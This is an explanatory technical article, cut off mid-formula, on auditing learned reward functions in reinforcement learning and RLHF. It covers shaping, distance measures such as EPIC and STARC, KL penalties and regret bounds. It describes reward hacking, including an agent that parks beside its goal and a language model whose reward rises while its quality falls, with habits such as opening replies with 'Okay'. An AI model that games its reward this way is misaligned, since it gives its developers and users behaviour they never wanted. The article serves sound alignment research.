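# Auditing a learned objective by what it makes optimal

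## What is a learned objective, and why judge it by what it makes optimal?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a step of behaviour or to an answer. In reinforcement learning, one of the main ways of training AI systems, a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn the highest total. A programmer can write the rule for chess in one line, giving a point for a win. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for considerate driving or for a good reply to a worried patient, so developers fit one to data about what people do or prefer, and the result is called a learned objective. It steers training, but it is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, where no one can simply read it. Auditing a learned objective means checking whether the behaviour it scores highest is what people wanted.

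### States, policies and returns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard picture. At each step, an agent's environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the state changes, and the reward function outputs a number. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. A trajectory is one run of states and actions, and its return is the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor a little below 1. An optimal policy has the highest average return.

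Suppose a robot stands in cell 2 of a row of four cells. At each step it can move left, move right or stay put. Entering cell 1 earns 1 point and entering cell 4 earns 3 points. Either one ends the run, and nothing else earns points. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left returns 1. Going right takes two steps and returns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the optimal policy goes right.

Now suppose that a computer estimates this reward function from data with one error, an extra reward of 0.5 for every step that ends in cell 3. Walking through cell 3 to cell 4 now returns 0.5 + 2.7 = 3.2, while staying in cell 3 forever returns 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + ... = 5. The new optimum is therefore to stop next to the goal and never reach it. Staying there returns nothing under the true reward function, so following the learned one loses the whole 2.7, and this loss is called the regret.

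By contrast, a learned function that doubles every true reward is off by as much as 3 points, six times the error in cell 3, yet the robot still walks to cell 4. This is the basic reason for judging a reward function by what it makes optimal. Training pushes towards the behaviour that scores highest, so an error matters if it changes which behaviour that is, and its size is a poor guide to the harm it does.

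### Learning from demonstrations

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* uses driving to show why anyone would learn a reward function. To write one by hand, a programmer would have to list every behaviour that matters and weigh them against each other, deciding, for instance, exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Recordings of people driving are much easier to get.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of working back from recordings of optimal behaviour to the reward function it is optimal for. One of their procedures describes each state by a few features, such as the car's average speed, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It starts with a random policy and looks for weights that give the expert's driving a higher return than that policy, by as wide a margin as possible. It then trains a new policy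 on the resulting reward, adds it to the policies being compared with the expert, and repeats the search.

A simpler method, behaviour cloning, copies the expert's actions without inferring their purpose. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a cloned policy stays tied to the conditions in which the expert acted, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. But demonstrations don't determine which reward the expert had. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. In the corridor, if cell 1 is worth 1 point, the robot goes right for any reward above about 1.11 in cell 4, so watching it go right doesn't show whether that reward is 1.2, 3 or 300. Ng and Russell narrowed the candidates by adding two sensible preferences that don't come from the data. They favoured rewards that are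 zero in most states and that make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one.

Some of the surviving candidates are dangerous. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a learner that watches a human driver. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the learner learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. This reward looks faultless on the recordings because the light and the good reasons for braking always occur together, but a car trained on it would probably be unsafe.

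### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, a backflip for example. The other main method therefore shows a person two trajectories, or two answers to the same question, and records which one the person prefers. To turn such choices into a reward function, developers need an assumption about how choices depend on scores, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$,

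$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. If one answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the first wins with probability 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 0.82. Only differences between answers to the same prompt have a meaning, and a score of 2.0 by itself has none.

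Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data set as probable as possible. If the person picked the answer that scored 0.5, the model had given that choice only an 18% chance, so the update moves the two scores closer together. Language model developers call the trained network a reward model. It is usually a language model with its last stage replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and produces one number.

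Both methods depend on assumptions about people. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an introduction to mathematical work on these questions, notes that no kind of data contains reward functions directly. Learning from demonstrations needs a model of how behaviour follows from preferences. Learning from comparisons assumes that the labels reflect an underlying reward, with some random noise. If labellers systematically favour long or flattering answers, the formula cannot separate that habit from quality, so the reward model learns the habit too.

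### From reward model to language model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual sequence, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. They then sample pairs of answers from it, collect human preferences between them and fit the reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The subtracted term is called the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

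This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a gushing one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the gushing one a point higher. The gushing answer's probability rises to about 23% with $\beta = 1$, 86% with $\beta = 0.25$, and almost 100% with $\beta = 0.1$.

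An auditor therefore can't identify the optimum of a language reward model without specifying $\beta$, the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the optimum is the single top-scoring answer, however bizarre, while a strong penalty keeps it close to what the starting model would have written. The penalty also hides faults in the reward model without removing them. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves variety. A developer who weakens the penalty or trains for longer gets more of whatever the reward model scores highest.

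Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so one can fit the language model directly to the preference data. The ratio of the two models' probabilities still contains a learned objective, which anyone who has both models can compute and query.

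### Where developers use learned rewards in 2026

Learned reward models are no longer the main source of reward in training language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmed checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code, are now the standard, because training can go on much longer against them before it goes wrong. For open-ended tasks, many developers use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. But a rubric covers only what its writers thought of, and Baldo and colleagues argue that preference models remain useful where quality is hard to write down.

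In practice, developers mix the methods. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a setup in which programs check logic and code, a learned model compares answers on tasks with no checkable result, and a judge grades research reports against a rubric. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another language model, fixed rules are precise but narrow, learned scoring models give a steady signal but are easier to exploit, and language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit but noisier. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes a stage of training against a publicly available reward model, but it leaves instruction-following prompts out of that stage because the reward model could not reliably judge complicated constraints.

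Learned rewards are more established outside text. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry model fitted to about 5 million human votes between pairs of images. In robotics, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that replace rewards written by hand for each task with a general learned evaluator.

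Baldo and colleagues trained a language model for 200 steps against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' judgements, and tracked quality on a separate counselling benchmark. The reward kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, when about 60% of replies opened with "Okay". In a parallel run on creative writing, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. It is hard to believe that any psychologist or reader wanted these habits, but the data did not rule them out, and training produced them.

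### Why audit the reward and not just the agent?

To find such faults, an auditor has to rely on human judgement about particular cases, because people learn a reward when nobody can write down the true one to compare it with. Researchers do have measures of the distance between two reward functions, and these work well for testing learning methods on problems where someone wrote down the true reward. Without it, a person can still judge a concrete case. Anyone shown a robot parked beside its goal, for example, can see that something is wrong. Most of the work of auditing is getting from a function with millions or billions of parameters to a few cases that a person can judge.

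One could collect those cases by training an agent and watching it, as most researchers do. Michaud and colleagues argue for examining the reward function itself, partly because it is simpler. They borrow an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive but not which turns they will take, so the goal is easier to describe than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap to widen as agents grow more capable and their methods become harder to follow, while human objectives stay about as complicated as they are now. The idea goes back to Ng and Russell, who held that the reward defines a task more succinctly and transferably than the policy does. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,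 caution that the reward a learner recovers may not transfer at all, because many rewards fit the same behaviour.

The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks for current language models. A goal that is short to describe may still be encoded in an enormous network; the image reward model just mentioned is built on a language model with 27 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional reward models for hard-to-check tasks and trains a single network both to write the answers and to judge them, so the judge is exactly as complicated as the agent. Any simplicity that remains is in what the judge ranks highest, not in how it works, which favours querying the judge over examining its internals.

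Their other argument, about where to lay the blame, seems to me the stronger one.

If an agent trained on a learned reward behaves badly, either the reward was wrong, or the reward was fine and training failed to find a good policy for it. Watching the agent does not show which. Liang and colleagues describe the same problem with robots, where the trained policy's performance depends on the evaluator, the learning algorithm and the control system together.

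Good behaviour can also be ambiguous, which is more worrying because it can hide a faulty reward. Suppose an agent trained on the faulty corridor reward explores too little. It walks to cell 4, collects 3.2 and never discovers that parking yields 5. Its behaviour looks perfect, but a better training algorithm, given the same reward, would produce the robot that parks. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore weak evidence that the reward function is right, and the fault appears only when someone optimises harder, possibly after deployment. Michaud and colleagues want to find such faults before training, and certainly before the agent is deployed.

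Policies are still worth studying. Michaud and colleagues accept that only the policy can reveal failures introduced by imperfect training, and they warn that their tools for examining rewards may miss problems and give a false sense of security. They also found that a reward function can follow a plainly wrong rule and still train a good agent, so an odd audit result does not by itself prove harm.

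Audits that query the reward function fall into three families:

- Computing the optimum means finding the policy, trajectory or answer that the function scores highest, if need be by training a fresh agent on it, and asking people whether they wanted that.
- Searching for errors means hunting for particular behaviour that scores well although people would reject it, whether or not it is the very best.
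- Asking counterfactual questions means changing one thing in the input, such as the brake light on the dashboard, and seeing whether the score moves.

Mechanistic inspection instead opens the network and studies its weights and internal activations to find out how it computes the score.

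## When do different reward functions ask for the same behaviour?

Two reward functions can have very different values and still make the same policy optimal, as doubling the rewards in the corridor showed. Reward functions with almost identical values can also rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a reward function whose values are all tiny. Flipping its sign hardly changes the numbers but turns the best policy into the worst. An auditor therefore first has to know which differences affect behaviour.

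### Scaling and shaping

Positive scaling is harmless because it multiplies every return by the same number. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a second harmless change, known as potential shaping. It takes any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replaces the reward $R$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

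where $s$ is the state the agent leaves, $a$ its action, $s'$ the state it enters and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The agent collects the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose state A leads to B, and B leads to a goal G where the run ends. The only reward is 1 for reaching G, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the return from A is 0.9. If $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = 10$ and $\Phi(G) = 0$, the step from A to B earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the step from B to G earns 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9. Anyone who saw only these two rewards would think the designer wanted the agent to reach B and avoid the goal. Yet the return from A is still 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9.

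The potentials cancel because whatever the agent collects on entering a state it pays back, with the right discount, on leaving. Over a trajectory from $s_0$ to $s_T$, the shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If a run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. The second depends only on where the agent starts, which the agent can't influence, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. If runs can end, the final states need a potential of zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) includes this condition in its definition. In the four-cell corridor from the previous section, giving the exit at cell 1 a potential of 5 would raise the return for leaving there from 1 to 5.5, and the robot would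 turn left.

A much smaller change can alter the optimum if it doesn't have this form. If the potentials are replaced with a bonus of 0.25 for each arrival at B, and the agent can walk back from B to A, going to the goal returns 0.25 + 0.9 = 1.15. Shuttling between A and B forever returns 0.25 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ...), or about 1.32, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. With the potentials, walking back gives a reward of −10, so a round trip returns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

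Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from scaling, any change to the reward that isn't potential shaping can change the optimal behaviour in some environment. They traced several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses of this kind. Even adding the same amount to every step can change the optimal behaviour when the agent controls how long a run lasts. In the corridor, an extra 0.5 per step makes standing still forever worth 5, compared with 3.65 for walking to cell 4.

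Shaping does affect learning, though. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets plain rewards but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of each action's value. The choice of potential can therefore speed up or slow down training. Two reward functions that make the same behaviour optimal can produce different agents if training stops early or gets stuck.

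### Measuring distance with EPIC

Shaping hardly changes returns, but correlating the returns of two equivalent reward functions over the same runs can still make them look different. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested this comparison in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, using a task where an agent on a line has to reach the middle. Two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The runs started in different places, so the leftover shaping term $\Phi(s_0)$ varied between runs and weakened the correlation.

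Their own measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes the shaping from each individual step. It first computes, for every state, the average reward for leaving it, over random actions and random destinations. A state with a high potential is expensive to leave, so its average is low, and this is how the potential shows up in the rewards. EPIC then corrects each step by subtracting the average for the state it leaves and adding $\gamma$ times the average for the state it enters. Finally it subtracts $\gamma$ times the overall average $\bar{R}$, which cancels any constant:

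$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\bar{R}(s') - \bar{R}(s) - \gamma\,\bar{R}$$

In the A–B–G example there are nine pairs of start and destination, counting those that the environment doesn't allow. Suppose only the move from B to G has any reward before shaping, and weight the pairs equally. The average for leaving A, B and G is then 0, 0.33 and 0 under the original reward, and 3, −6.67 and 3 under the shaped one. After the correction the two agree:

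| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 9 | 0.20 |
| B to G | 1 | −9 | 0.57 |

EPIC then removes the effect of scale by computing the correlation $\rho$ between the two corrected rewards over a collection of steps. It defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

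Gleave and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated maze where a point has to travel round a wall to a goal. They fitted reward functions to artificial data generated from a known true reward, measured each function's distance from that reward, and trained new agents on each function. They also wrote one reward by hand to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward except near a "mirage" far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The distances below come from steps an agent took at random. The returns are calculated under the true reward, and returns nearer zero are better.

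| Reward used in training | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to numerical labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

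Among the four learned rewards, those at a small distance from the true reward produced good agents, even in a maze that the reward had never covered. This is an easy test, because there are only four rewards, two close to the truth and two far from it. The measure failed on the mirage, which it placed closer to the truth than any learned reward, because random movement rarely reached the spot where the mirage and the true reward differ. When the researchers mixed random steps with an expert's, the mirage's distance rose to 0.397. They point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box has the same weakness, since it can only detect faults on the steps it tries.

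They also proved that EPIC limits regret. The return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward over the comparison steps, and $K$ measures how badly those steps under-represent what the optimal policies do. At best $K$ is 1, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ a distance of 0.01 then guarantees a loss of no more than 1.6 times the typical reward. But if the comparison steps are spread evenly over an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, $K$ can be as high as 40,000, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

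### DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data contain such a step, so a learned reward's score for it is close to arbitrary, yet EPIC uses that score when correcting the rewards for real steps. The paper's alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), samples next states from a model of the environment, so it mostly evaluates the reward on steps that could occur.

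Wulfe and colleagues compared a reward fitted to numerical labels with one fitted to comparisons, in a simulated task where a robot arm reaches for a target. Agents trained on the label-based reward earned 82.3 on average, and those trained on the comparison-based reward earned 32.8. EPIC nevertheless put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165, than the label-based one, at 0.182. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the comparison-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one. DARD's advantage depends on the environment behaving the same way after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps all earn nearly the same reward, because its correction then removes most of the signal and leaves the noise.

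STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) widens the class of rewards that count as the same. Suppose that pressing a button sends a robot to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for either outcome, and another gives 10 for room 1 and −8 for room 2. The average is 1 in both cases, so the difference doesn't change any policy's expected return, but EPIC and DARD treat the two as different. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when scaling, shaping and this kind of redistribution turn one into the other. Skalse and colleagues remove all three. In one version, they choose any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and remove shaping by using the expected return from each state under that policy as the potential. They then average over the possible outcomes of each action, scale the result to a standard size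 and measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

This gives a stronger guarantee. Regret matters relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the rewards, which shaping can increase without limit, as the 9 and −9 above illustrate. A STARC distance bounds worst-case relative regret from above and below, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for that regret to be low. In 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC.

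The improvement is harder to achieve in large environments, where STARC has to be estimated from samples. On the robot arm, Skalse and colleagues measured the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it. The distance should have been 0, but they estimated it at 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. The estimates still put their test rewards in the right order, with a sign-flipped copy furthest away at 1.71, but a single estimate means little by itself. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adds that STARC's expected returns take a lot of computation, and that EPIC and DARD both work less well when the data cover few of the possible steps. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and destination, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can try only about 400 steps. The paper's alternative adds further averages to EPIC's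 correction to make it less sensitive to missing steps.

All these measures only compare two reward functions, so they need a reference that is already known to be good. When nobody has written down the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest either using a reward model trained on an unusually large set of human judgements, or comparing many learned rewards and trusting the largest group that agree. That agreement would be weak evidence if the rewards were learned from the same data, since a habit of the labellers would show up in all of them.

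### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

Without a reference reward, a person has to inspect the learned reward directly, and shaping can make a sensible reward look absurd. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) search for the shaping potential that makes the reward easiest to read, then plot the result. Because they only add shaping, the plotted reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the original.

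The search needs a numerical proxy for "easy to read", and they try two. The first is the average absolute reward, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Over the two steps of the A–B–G example, the shaped values 9 and −9 average 9 in absolute value, while the original 0 and 1 average 0.5, so the original scores better. The second is the average change in reward from one step to the next, which favours smooth curves. A small neural network supplies the potentials, and the search adjusts it to lower the chosen measure. The search uses only the reward function's outputs.

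The method was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square, disguised with three kinds of shaping: the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials. It recovered something close to the original reward each time. It also worked on a non-sparse reward for following a particular diagonal path.

Simplification worked less well on rewards learned from data. On the grid, rewards fitted to comparisons still looked very noisy afterwards, though the goal tended to stand out more, and rewards fitted to demonstrations were even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the simplified curves were much cleaner than the originals but kept some noise. Shaped copies of the true reward had no noise after simplification in the same environment, so Jenner and Gleave conclude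 that the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned reward. This is useful to an auditor, because noise that no potential can remove is not harmless shaping. However, their only evidence is the plots, and they did not measure whether people find more faults with the simplified version. Rewards with the same optimal behaviour may still produce different agents, since the shaping that simplification removes may have been what made the task learnable.

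### What comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues (2022) work out which of these differences can be settled by the data used to fit a reward, assuming unlimited data and labellers whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If people compare short fragments of behaviour, including single steps, the data determine the reward of every possible step. If they compare only whole runs from the start, the data can't detect shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, or determine the rewards of unreachable steps. Perfectly consistent labellers reveal only which of two options has the higher reward, whereas the rate of disagreement among labellers who make errors also shows how much higher it is.

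For a language model, the prompt is the starting state. Only score differences between answers to the same prompt count, so the data don't determine what constant is added to each prompt's scores. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions predict the same choices and have the same optimum under a KL penalty. In the earlier example of a plain and a gushing answer, adding 50 points to both leaves the gushing answer's probability at 23%. Doubling both scores raises it to 45% if the penalty strength $\beta$ is fixed, because doubling has the same effect as halving $\beta$, whereas doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour for the robot in the corridor.

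*Poolwise* (2026) explains how the free constant for each prompt affects comparisons of scores across prompts. A reward model could score every answer to a medical question above every answer to a coding question without changing its training loss or its accuracy on pairs. An auditor who sorted a large collection of prompts and answers by raw score might then find mostly medical prompts at the top and learn nothing about which answers to a given question the model scores highest. Comparing the same answer's scores under two prompts has the same problem, because the change in score includes the difference between the two constants. Fitting the model to numerical ratings instead of comparisons does penalise shifts in these constants.

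A more troublesome ambiguity is what the score differences mean. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a reward can fit people's choices exactly only if those choices contain no cycles, such as one answer beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. But choices shaped by a labeller's habit, such as a consistent taste for familiar formats, can also be free of cycles. Without further assumptions, no number of comparisons can separate that habit from what people would choose if they paid full attention.

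### When the environment changes

Scaling and shaping preserve the optimal behaviour in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. With a different discount factor, shaping can change which behaviour is optimal. If the potentials in the A–B–G example assume a discount factor of 0.9 but the agent plans with 0.5, shuttling between A and B returns 5.3, while reaching the goal returns only 4.5.

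Other reward functions make the same behaviour optimal only in certain environments. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks C above B. While A is available, the agent goes to A and nobody can see the mistake. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least. Gleave and colleagues also built two rewards for a small grid, one with a large penalty for falling off a cliff. Both make the same path optimal when every move succeeds, but if the agent sometimes slips, only the reward with the cliff penalty makes it optimal to take a detour that loses 1 point. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although a test in the grid without slipping would find identical behaviour.

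Suppose that after deployment the button always leads to room 2. Pressing it then earns 1 under the first reward function and −8 under the second, though the two were interchangeable during training. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2022 for rewards that depend on where a step ends. If the data can't distinguish such redistributions, the learned reward's average for an action could take any value wherever that action's outcome probabilities change. A STARC distance computed in the training environment would be zero for the two button rewards. EPIC would separate them, but its corrections rely on scores for steps that may never have appeared in the training data.

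## What does training a new agent on the reward reveal?

Distance measures need a second reward function that someone already trusts. An auditor who has only the learned one can still examine the behaviour it ranks highest, but finding that behaviour is the hard part. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward function misspecified in an environment if its optimal policy earns less true return than the best possible policy.

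### Computing an optimum

In a small world, a computer can find the optimum exactly with value iteration. It keeps a table that estimates the best return available from each state, with every estimate starting at zero. In each round it goes through every state and, for each action, adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the state the action leads to. The highest of these sums becomes the state's new estimate.

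The faulty corridor reward from the first section gives 1 for entering cell 1, 3 for entering cell 4 and 0.5 for every step that ends in cell 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, value iteration goes as follows:

| Round | Estimate for cell 2 | Best action in cell 2 | Estimate for cell 3 | Best action in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Go left and exit | 3 | Go right and exit |
| 2 | 3.2 | Go right | 3.2 | Stay |
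| 3 | 3.38 | Go right | 3.38 | Stay |
| Limit | 5 | Go right | 5 | Stay |

After one round, leaving through cell 4 still looks best from cell 3, because the table does not yet reflect that the robot can collect the 0.5 repeatedly. From the second round on, parking looks better. Each further round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 5, so the estimates come within 0.01 of the limit after about 52 rounds.

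Value iteration needs a list of all states and a description of where each action leads. A robot with continuously varying joint angles has no such list, so researchers use reinforcement learning instead. This produces a policy that does well under the learned reward but isn't guaranteed to be optimal, so its return is only a lower bound on the optimal return.

### Why a low test error is not enough

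Developers more often check a reward model by measuring how well it predicts data held back from training. Suppose an agent can choose between action *a*, which has a true reward of 1, and actions *b* and *c*, which have a true reward of 0. In the held-out data, *a* makes up 50% of the examples, *b* 49.9% and *c* 0.1%. The model scores *a* and *b* correctly but gives *c* a score of 10. Its mean error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which is small compared with the difference of 1 between the true rewards. But an agent that maximizes the model's score will choose *c* and get a true reward of 0.

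Testing the model on random comparisons wouldn't help much, because only about one pair in 500 includes *c*, and so the model gets at most 0.2% of pairs wrong. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a similar result for language reward models. It treats the learned reward as the true reward mixed with random noise, and finds that accuracy alone may not predict how far training against the model will go wrong.

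A low enough mean error guarantees the right optimum. To rate *c* above *a*, the model has to overrate *c* by more than 1, and because *c* is so rare, an error of 1 on it adds only 0.001 to the mean. Any mean error below 0.001 rules this mistake out. If each action made up a third of the data, any mean error below 0.33 would be enough. The required accuracy depends on how rare the rarest available action is. A language model can produce far more answers than any data set could hold, so nearly all of them make up close to none of the data, and no realistic test error is low enough to guarantee the right optimum.

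A policy's coverage factor is the largest factor by which it makes any action more common than it is in the test data. In general, the model's average error on the actions the policy chooses is at most the mean test error times this factor. Always choosing *c* raises its share from 0.1% to 100%, a factor of 1,000. With a mean test error of 0.01, the bound is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, exactly the model's error on *c*.

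Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, use a coverage argument of this kind to bound regret in terms of prediction error. They first subtract from each score the average score for answers to the same prompt, so that the harmless constants from the previous section don't count as errors. The constants also matter in training, because a model that can't represent them may distort the differences between answers while trying to fit them. Lee and colleagues give a case where fitting differences between numerical ratings succeeds but fitting the ratings themselves fails.

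Collecting more test data is a slow way to fix a flawed reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a model with one good answer and many rare bad ones that the reward overrates. If there are 1,000 bad answers with a combined probability of 0.1%, the paper's theorem implies that even after experts label 1.8 million answers sampled from the starting model, there is a 95% chance that enough bad answers remain uncorrected for hard optimisation to find them. About 20,000 labels are enough if the sampling favours answers that later training might make common. The calculation assumes that each label corrects only the answer it is attached to. Real reward models generalise from their labels, so they may need fewer, but they can also generalise wrongly.

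### What a penalty changes

The KL penalty limits how common training can make a rare action. Suppose the starting policy chooses the three actions as often as they occur in the data. The formula from the first section then gives these probabilities, where a higher $\beta$ means a stronger penalty:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Chance of *a*, learned reward | Chance of *c*, learned reward | Chance of *a*, true reward |
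|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 92.2% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 10.1% | 62.2% |
| 5 | 54.7% | 0.7% | 55.0% |

Since only *a* earns any true reward, the chance of *a* is also the true average reward, which is 0.5 for the starting policy. Training on a badly wrong reward improves the policy slightly with a penalty of 2 or 5, but makes it far worse with a penalty of 1.

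Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that fits this pattern. In the notation used here,

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})$$

where $C$ is the largest coverage factor among the policies that lie between the one trained on the learned reward and the one trained on the true reward. The variance of the error is about 0.1 in the example. With $\beta = 1$, $C$ is 922 and the bound is 46, which is useless. With $\beta = 5$, $C$ is only 6.6 and the bound falls to 0.07.

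However, regret here measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy under the same penalty, after subtracting the penalty from each policy's reward. A small bound therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. At $\beta = 5$, even a perfect reward function would raise the chance of *a* only from 50% to 55%.

*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) explains why such guarantees depend on the penalty. Without a penalty, two policies can earn almost the same reward while always choosing different actions, so data from one may not cover the other at all. With a penalty, the probabilities of any near-optimal policy must stay within a limited ratio of the starting policy's.

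In control tasks, an action also affects which states come next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore compare how often two policies visit each combination of state and action. They consider a proxy, meaning any reward function that stands in for the true one, whose correlation with the true reward is $\rho$ on the behaviour of some base policy. For any policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does, they prove that

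$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

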